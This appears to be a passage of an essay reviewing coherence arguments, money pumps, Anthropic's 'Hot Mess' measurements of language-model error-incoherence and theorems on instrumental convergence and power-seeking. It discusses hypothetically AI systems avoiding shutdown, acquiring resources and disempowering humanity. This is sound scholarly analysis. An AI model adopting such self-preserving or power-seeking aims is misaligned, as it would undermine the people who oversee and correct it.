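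Suppose a trader is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. He is willing to swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, so he could lose any amount by repeating these swaps, without minding any of them. Taken together, his preferences imply that every sum of money is as good as every other, so by that standard he would gain nothing by becoming coherent.

People with a few inconsistencies don't treat everything as equally good. Nadia has many uses for money, and her desire for it is probably steadier than her preference for mushrooms over onions. That gives her a reason to give up one of her pizza preferences. This reason comes from her other concerns, so someone without them might not have it.

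Even if she decides to change, the money pump doesn't tell her what to change to. There are six strict rankings of three pizzas, and any of them would break the circle:

| New ranking, best first | Preferences she must reverse |
| --- | --- |
| Onion, pineapple, mushroom | Mushroom over onion |
| Pineapple, mushroom, onion | Onion over pineapple |
| Mushroom, onion, pineapple | Pineapple over mushroom |
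| Onion, mushroom, pineapple | Mushroom over onion, pineapple over mushroom |
| Pineapple, onion, mushroom | Onion over pineapple, mushroom over onion |
| Mushroom, pineapple, onion | Pineapple over mushroom, onion over pineapple |

If Nadia reverses as few preferences as possible, three rankings remain, and each pizza comes first in one of them and last in another. She could choose among them by reversing her weakest preference, but she would need a reason for adopting that rule besides wanting to avoid losing pennies. So even if we were certain that she would become coherent, we couldn't predict which pizza she would like best.

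Bales points out that an incoherent agent may also have a reason not to create a coherent one. He has in mind an AI system that trains its successor, but the problem is the same if Nadia builds a robot to buy her pizza. If she gives it the first ranking in the table, it will pay to swap mushroom for onion. Nadia prefers mushroom to onion, so she would consider this worse than wasting the money. Every other ranking in the table has a similar drawback.

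### Training and selection

Training can change an agent whether or not the agent cares about its losses. Levine suggests that competition may select for agents that act as if they were maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, already scores their actions with a numerical reward. But an agent trained this way often doesn't adopt the reward as its goal, especially in situations unlike those in training.

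Training can remove an inconsistency only if it arises during training and lowers the score. If an assistant never buys a gym membership in training, nothing in training would correct how it buys them. Correcting the inconsistency also has to be more useful than other improvements the same effort could bring. Bales notes that developers who want an AI system to stop losing money on the stock market might do better to teach it more about finance than to make its preferences consistent.

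Developers may also be correcting differences between a system's values and its owner's, rather than incoherence. In one of Grace's examples, an owner won't pay $13 for a red ball, but her AI system buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system isn't contradicting itself, since a red ball on Tuesday is a different good from a red ball on Wednesday. The owner still has a reason to retrain it, because the two of them together have wasted money. Retraining pushes the system towards the owner's exchange rates, so it would make the system coherent only to the extent that the owner is.

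Some organisations under heavy competition have kept procedures that can produce cycles. Bales gives the example of a company board with three directors who vote on options X, Y and Z:

| Director | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| Alice | Z, X, Y |
| Bob | X, Y, Z |
| Carol | Y, Z, X |

A board of three directors can vote two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X, even though each director's preferences are transitive. Companies still decide by majority vote, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits. Democracies can also reverse their policies when a new party takes office, yet many compete well with other countries.

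These examples suggest that selection would remove the inconsistencies that occur often and cause large losses, but leave many of the others. The examples are weaker evidence about AI systems, because developers can redesign an AI system more freely than a country can redesign its constitution. Selection can also favour cyclical choices, as it could for the birds whose best choice of food depended on what they could fall back on.

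### Competitors who exploit the inconsistency

A competitor can exploit Nadia only if he knows her preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and can supply the pizzas. Bales adds that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that nobody will attempt. Nadia could still lose money without an exploiter if ordinary offers happened to arrive in the wrong order, but she would need to fix only the inconsistencies that such offers expose.

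Becoming coherent would also do little to protect her from most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Even if she maximised expected utility, a fraudster could lie to her about the toppings, and a better-informed investor could sell her bad shares. Bales allows that AI systems might be easier to money-pump than people, since a rival who obtained a system's source code could search it for inconsistencies.

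Exploitation makes agents more coherent only if the victims learn from it, or lose so much that more coherent agents replace them. A trader who makes a penny from Nadia each day has no reason to tell her that she is losing money, and would rather keep her in business than ruin her.

Bales's larger target is the argument that advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers because they would otherwise be exploitable. He rejects all three of the claims it needs:

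- *Violating any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms makes an agent exploitable.* For continuity, there is only Gustafsson's "almost" money pump. An agent that violates the axiom might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, however tiny, but that isn't a guaranteed loss.
- *Advanced AI systems won't be exploitable.* Bales thinks that the costs of complete immunity, including the computing it would take, probably outweigh the benefits.
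- *Knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.* It doesn't unless we also know something about the utility function, as Shah's example shows.

I think the arguments support little more than the weaker claim that these pressures will push AI systems some way towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a real danger. The push might be large for a system that trades all day against skilled opponents and negligible for one that summarises documents.

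### Values that change with the situation

Some people doubt that intelligent agents develop towards maximising one utility function. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a LessWrong post by DragonGod, defines strong coherence as having final goals that never change. A strongly coherent agent's choices are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world.

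DragonGod argues that no known animal is like this, and that AI systems produced by current training methods probably won't be either. The argument draws on shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how values form. On this account, values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, and experience strengthens or weakens them. For example, friendship and play helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people now value them for their own sake. DragonGod describes these claims as low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on which environments select for coherence.

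An agent whose values depend on context doesn't necessarily waste anything. Someone who wants silence in a library and music at a party has consistent preferences, and a utility function that takes the place into account would fit her choices. A change in her values over time needn't be wasteful either. If she buys climbing gear at 20 and sells it cheaply at 50 because she now prefers gardening, she has still had 30 years of climbing.

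It is different if she joins a gym every January, paying a £30 joining fee and £20 for the month, and cancels every February. If the gym also sells a one-month pass for £35, she could get the same month for £15 less. She can fix this by buying the pass, without settling how much she likes exercise.

A commenter on the post proposed a compromise in which agents tend to resolve the conflicts they notice, at least among things they care about a lot, so that their different values stop interfering with each other. But the commenter thought agents won't need or want to become utility maximisers in everything, because that would mean changing themselves in ways that conflict with their present values. DragonGod raised a similar question when he asked another commenter whether he would take a pill that turned him into a maximiser of one simple utility function.

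Others replied that an agent that wouldn't become coherent itself could still build a coherent one. People with changeable values are already trying to build advanced AI systems, and nothing in principle prevents someone from putting a system inside a loop that scores possible plans against a fixed goal. DragonGod answered that we don't know how to design a sophisticated agent of that kind, and that even if such agents are possible, it doesn't follow that anyone will build them. This seems right about what the arguments prove, but it gives little reassurance that a determined designer won't eventually succeed.

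### The "hot mess" experiments

Greater intelligence might even make agents less coherent. Bales mentions a finding that many animals follow the axioms of expected utility more closely than people do. This may be because an agent that notices more detail has more preferences to keep consistent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related idea on language models. Theirs is the Anthropic measure mentioned earlier, which divides the average error into two parts:

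error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence, as the current version of the paper calls it, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and we measure error by squaring the distance from it:

| Answers, each equally common | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
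| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 or 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that compares probabilities. Two other versions gave similar results. The team usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes, for example to its own survival. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

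Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain some of this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to the same question into those with shorter and longer reasoning. The answers with longer reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. They found the same pattern in the software repairs.

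When the experimenters raised the amount of reasoning allowed, however, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini, variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

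The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions and higher on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. The experimenters also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger ones were more accurate, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error.

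Finally, the paper reports an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, people, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. This shows how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent", but is weak evidence about how the entities behave.

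Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that bias would come to dominate in systems that developers have trained towards a badly chosen objective.

### What the critics say

In a February 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM complains, among other things, that the paper's abstract emphasises the cases in which error-incoherence rose as models grew, although it stayed level or fell in most of the experiments. In tests of another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

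Another complaint is that the measure is a ratio. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its error comes from variance. The ratio can also rise while a model's variance falls. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 80%.

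RobertM also objects to the use of the imitation experiment. The small models in it had high bias because they couldn't follow the program, which is weak evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

In their reply, the researchers accepted some of these points. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had studied only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. They also agreed that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. RobertM thought the paper could fairly have reported that error-incoherence rises with task length, and I agree that this is its strongest result. The evidence on model size is too mixed to support a prediction about much more capable systems.

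### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent preferences

To measure error-incoherence, we compare repeated attempts at the same task with a correct answer. We don't need a correct answer to test whether a utility function fits an agent's choices, so an agent can have inconsistent preferences without inconsistent errors, or the reverse. If Nadia makes the same circular trades every day, and we count keeping her penny as the correct result, all of her error is bias and her error-incoherence is 0. Yet no utility function over pizzas fits her choices. Ivan maximised one utility function throughout, but his choice of shares varied because he read the court judgment only as carefully as was worthwhile, so some of his error was variance.

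To connect the two, experimenters would need long tasks that involve trade-offs. They might have an AI agent run a simulated hospital a hundred times, offering it trades between money, staff time and patients' health at various rates. They could check whether a single utility function fits the agent's choices within each run, then compare the functions from different runs.

Suppose the number of patients saved varies widely between runs. If the same utility function fits every run, apart from occasional slips, the agent has stable preferences but acts on them unreliably. If a different function fits each run, the agent is coherent within a run but has no single set of exchange rates. If no function fits even one run, and this becomes more common as the runs get longer, longer tasks would be making the agent incoherent in both senses. The "hot mess" experiments can't distinguish these cases,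 because they measured how far the results were from a target, not what the models gave up to get them.

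## Does seeking resources and power require a utility function?

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to seek money, computing power and control over people, whatever it ultimately wants. The underlying thesis, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. If seeking these things depended on having a single utility function, an AI system with incomplete or circular preferences might be an exception.

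Omohundro argued in an early version from 2008 that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain drives unless their makers took care to prevent it. On his account, a system would try to become rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility. It would also protect itself and its utility function from interference, and acquire resources. His argument therefore includes a utility function from an early step.

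The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 version refers only to goals. He claims that certain things would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the usual candidates, including survival, keeping the same final goals, resources, information and greater intelligence, and suggests that most of them are forms of power.

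### Three chances out of four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose Elsa is choosing a holiday. One train goes only to the coast. Another goes to a junction, where she can change for the lakes, the forest or the mountains. She can't turn back. There are 24 ways to rank the four places, and the coast comes first in 6 of them. If all 24 are equally likely, the junction train is best in three cases out of four. If Elsa is instead an AI system and the coast is shutdown, then in three cases out of four the system does best by staying on.

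In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s, and R(s) is its reward for being in s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward at the next step counts relative to the same reward now. If the reward for each place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and Elsa stays permanently wherever she ends up, the coast has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three such rewards.

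Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among states. They prove that if one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many reassignments make the larger set optimal as the smaller one. Whenever Elsa likes the coast best, for example, swapping the rewards for the coast and the lakes makes the junction train her best choice.

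The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy and always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues point out that AI systems rarely learn optimal policies, and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. The theorem also counts every reassignment equally, so it doesn't predict which goals AI systems will have. Developers try to choose good reward functions, as the paper acknowledges, which makes some reassignments much more likely than others. If nine travellers in ten loved the sea, the coast train would usually be the best choice, even though it offers fewer options.

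Moving to the more powerful position isn't always optimal either. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3, but the first move is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen when the more powerful position is a detour. Suppose three villages lie along a one-way path, and a walker can join it at the first or the second. Joining at the first lets her reach all three, but if she prefers the second or the third, she gets there sooner by joining at the second.

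A bounded agent may also be unable to use options that exist. Some series of choices would lead you to buy next week's winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a bounded agent's power by the best plan it knows. Suppose one door leads to two places that are easy to find, and another leads to one that is easy to find and two that are almost impossible to find. With the same rewards as before, an optimal agent has more power behind the second door (3/4 against 2/3), while a bounded agent has more behind the first (2/3 against 1/2).

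### Choosers that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. They describe a chooser by a setting, such as a list of utilities, which someone could rearrange. Roughly, the chooser is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if every setting that makes it favour A has n rearrangements of its own that make it favour B. It follows that, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

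(the number that favour B) ≥ n × (the number that favour A).

For Elsa, A is the coast, B is the other three places, and n is 3. Suppose the four places have scores of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. The table shows how likely she is to take the coast train under four rules. The satisficer picks at random among places that score at least 5. The noisy chooser picks each place with probability proportional to e^(score/5).

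| Score of the coast | Picks the highest score | Picks the lowest score | Satisficer | Noisy chooser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 55% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each row covers 6 of the 24 possible orders. Like the maximiser, the noisy chooser favours the coast in 6 orders and the junction in 18. The satisficer favours neither train in 12 orders and the junction in the other 12. Even someone who always picks the worst place usually takes the junction train, because the worst place is usually beyond the junction.

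The setting can be something other than a list of utilities. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples it is a number from 1 to 6, and the chooser picks A only if the number is 1. The theorem can therefore cover incoherent agents too. Suppose Elsa's preferences among the four places are circular, like Nadia's among pizzas, and she compares the places two at a time in a random order, keeping the winner each time. If she goes to the coast more than half the time, swapping the coast and the lakes in her preferences would make her go to the lakes more than half the time. Swapping the coast with the forest or the mountains would have the same effect for those places. So for every setting that favours the coast, three corresponding settings favour the junction, even though no utility function over the four places fits her preferences.

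But this doesn't show that Elsa seeks options. If she drew the name of a place from a hat, she would also take the junction train three times out of four, and the theorem covers that rule as well. A better test is whether she would give something up to keep her options open. A maximiser pays a higher fare to the junction only if one of the places beyond it is worth the money. Someone who draws from a hat pays whatever the fare is for either train, so her trips to the junction aren't evidence that she values having a choice.

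Some agents aren't retargetable at all. If Elsa goes to the coast out of habit, whatever her scores are, rearranging them won't send her elsewhere. The same is true if she has never found the junction. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player explores a temple. An algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so developers couldn't send it elsewhere by changing its rewards. A better explorer could find a sword a few rooms away. If it stayed in the first room because a key there was worth more than the sword, developers could make it leave by swapping the two rewards.

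What the agent is choosing between also matters. If Elsa is a satisficer who picks a train instead of a place, and she would be happy with any of the four places, she takes each train half the time. The extra places beyond the junction make no difference. In the video game, the player has five possible first moves. If only one avoids death, an agent that is retargetable over first moves will usually pick one of the other four and die.

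In the game examples, the setting is the reward that developers use in training, and the trained agent needn't contain a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can teach many different tasks. That seems plausible, but we can't infer which kind of agent developers will ask for from the fact that a method could produce many kinds.

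### When several utility functions must agree

Omar, the fruit trader, prefers a trade only if it raises both of his utility functions, which value an orange at 2 and 4 apples. Suppose he can trade 2 apples for a voucher, which he can then exchange for either 3 apples or an orange. If he gets the voucher and takes the apples, both functions rise by 1. So he prefers getting the voucher to refusing it, although he has no preference between 3 apples and an orange.

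An agent like Omar will therefore seek a resource if every one of its utility functions values the resource more than what the agent gives up to get it. But each function must value the resource based on how the agent will actually use it. Suppose a committee of two is sharing a pizza and can spend £1 of their shared money on a voucher for one extra topping. One member would pay £3 for pepperoni and nothing for mushrooms, and the other the reverse. If each expects to choose the topping, both will vote to buy the voucher. But whichever topping they get, one of them would rather have kept the money.

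They could toss a coin for the topping, since each would then expect a benefit worth £1.50. They could also buy two vouchers and get both toppings. Money is usually easy to divide like this, so disagreements about how to spend it often won't stop an agent from wanting more. But an agent may not want more of a resource if its functions disagree about the main thing the resource provides. Thornley's proposed agents have no preference between early and late shutdown, so they wouldn't pay for something that only kept them running longer.

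### When power doesn't rank the options

Tarsney studies agents that maximise expected utility, with utility functions generated by a random process. The process must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, and it must almost never produce an agent indifferent to everything. He compares positions by which lotteries over outcomes an agent could still bring about from each one.

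In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does, and more. A random agent is then more likely to choose it, if the agent breaks ties at random. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, almost every such agent strictly prefers it, and will give up a little or take a small risk to reach it. Tarsney argues that survival often gives an agent more power in one of these senses, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information doesn't remove any options either, since the agent can ignore it.

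These results are also relevant to agents like Omar. If a position is better under every utility function that isn't constant, an agent with several such functions will prefer it too. But Tarsney assumes that the utility function used to evaluate a position also determines the later choices, which isn't true of the pizza committee.

Most real choices close some options and open others. Elsa can't reach the coast from the junction, so neither train offers everything the other does. Tarsney also considers comparisons that let us rename the outcomes, so that going to the coast counts as a copy of going to the lakes. If one position offers a copy of everything another does, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first position as the second.

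Even then, many pairs of positions have no ranking. Suppose one travel company lets Elsa cross off one of the four places, then sends her to one of the others at random. A second company lets her name a favourite. It sends her there half the time, and to each of the others a sixth of the time. Her expected utilities, if she uses each offer as well as she can, are:

| Elsa's utilities | Cross one off | Name a favourite |
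| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for one place, 1 for each of the others | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one place, 0 for each of the others | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Someone who is easy to please wants protection from the worst place, while someone who is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. To predict which offer a stranger will take, we need to know which kind of person is more common. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

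The problem mostly disappears if an agent might gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would value this highly, so many of them would take large risks to get it if their alternatives were poor. If AI systems instead operate among many rivals of similar strength, seeking power will be dangerous and take many resources, and the theorems may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

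Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly chosen desires would bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow also argues for a bias towards keeping options open, but doubts that this supports the usual fears about power. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

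Gallow's other complaint is that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney accepts that his first results are mathematically simple, but replies that they are still informative because they show that agents may give something up to gain power. He also agrees that power in his sense needn't disadvantage anyone else. Suppose some friends are ordering pizza, and each would go along with any topping that another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They become rivals only if they want different things and won't give way.

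### Would an agent pursue what is useful?

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal realisation:* certain things would help with a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

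Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A single utility function can represent this by counting the harm as well as the money. If an agent has several utility functions and prefers an option only when all of them favor it, one function that counts the harm heavily is enough to stop the agent from preferring robbery, but not enough to make the agent prefer not to rob. When the functions disagree, the agent has a preferential gap and might do either.

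Sharadin raises an earlier difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means for something to promote a goal, and Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts support the dangerous form of the thesis.

Tarsney considers that an agent might dislike seeking power, but replies that if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so it may still tend to seek power overall. Thorstad answers that we do know something. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who would rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one.

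Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how we describe the outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reassignments of rewards favour going there. The same problem arises with Elsa's trains if we list twelve hotels on the coast as separate outcomes. There are then 15 outcomes in all, and the coast train is best in 12 of the 15 cases.

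If we count the twelve hotels as one outcome because Elsa doesn't care which she gets, we also have to ask how much she cares about the difference between the lakes and the forest. To decide which outcomes to count separately, we have to know something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge. This seems to me the most serious objection to using the count as a forecast.

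Thorstad's evidence that AI systems would have decent values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered that it wouldn't give people tumours to speed up its research. This is only a stated choice by an old model, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences were a poor guide to how hard they worked.

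Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit, though it could still be true. Turner and colleagues worry that developers may find it hard to specify goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Whether developers can do this depends on training, so counting reward functions can't settle it.

### Does the argument go in a circle?

Wentworth's coherence argument needs a measuring stick, meaning a resource that the agent wants more of. A natural reason to choose money is that almost any goal gives an agent some use for it, which is instrumental convergence. But many arguments for instrumental convergence begin with an agent that has coherent goals. If we apply both arguments to an unfamiliar AI system, we might reason as follows:

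1. The system wants money, because money is useful for almost any utility function it could have.
2. If it had no utility function, it would waste money.
3. A capable system that wants money won't waste it, so this one has a utility function.
4. It will therefore seek money.

This is circular, because the first step already assumes that the system has a utility function.

The coherence argument can avoid circular reasoning if we have separate evidence that the system wants money. For example, we could offer a trading program the same goods at two prices and see whether it always takes the cheaper offer. Nadia would pass this test despite her circular preferences, and her pizza trades would then count as evidence against a utility function over pizzas and money. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about an agent that cares only about its final state also avoids circular reasoning, because it doesn't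 involve a resource.

The convergence arguments don't depend on the coherence argument either. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent has a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli assume only that someone could retarget the agent. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but is sceptical of the argument that they must do so to avoid losses.

An agent can also have a utility function without wanting resources. A hermit who wants to own as little as possible could satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom while giving away any money he received. Shah's utility function over histories rewards an agent for whatever it does, so it could fit an agent that never acquires anything.

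An agent can gather resources without having a utility function over everything it buys. If Nadia earns £80 a day and a trader leads her through her circular pizza preferences 20 times, charging a penny per cycle, she still ends the day £79.80 richer.
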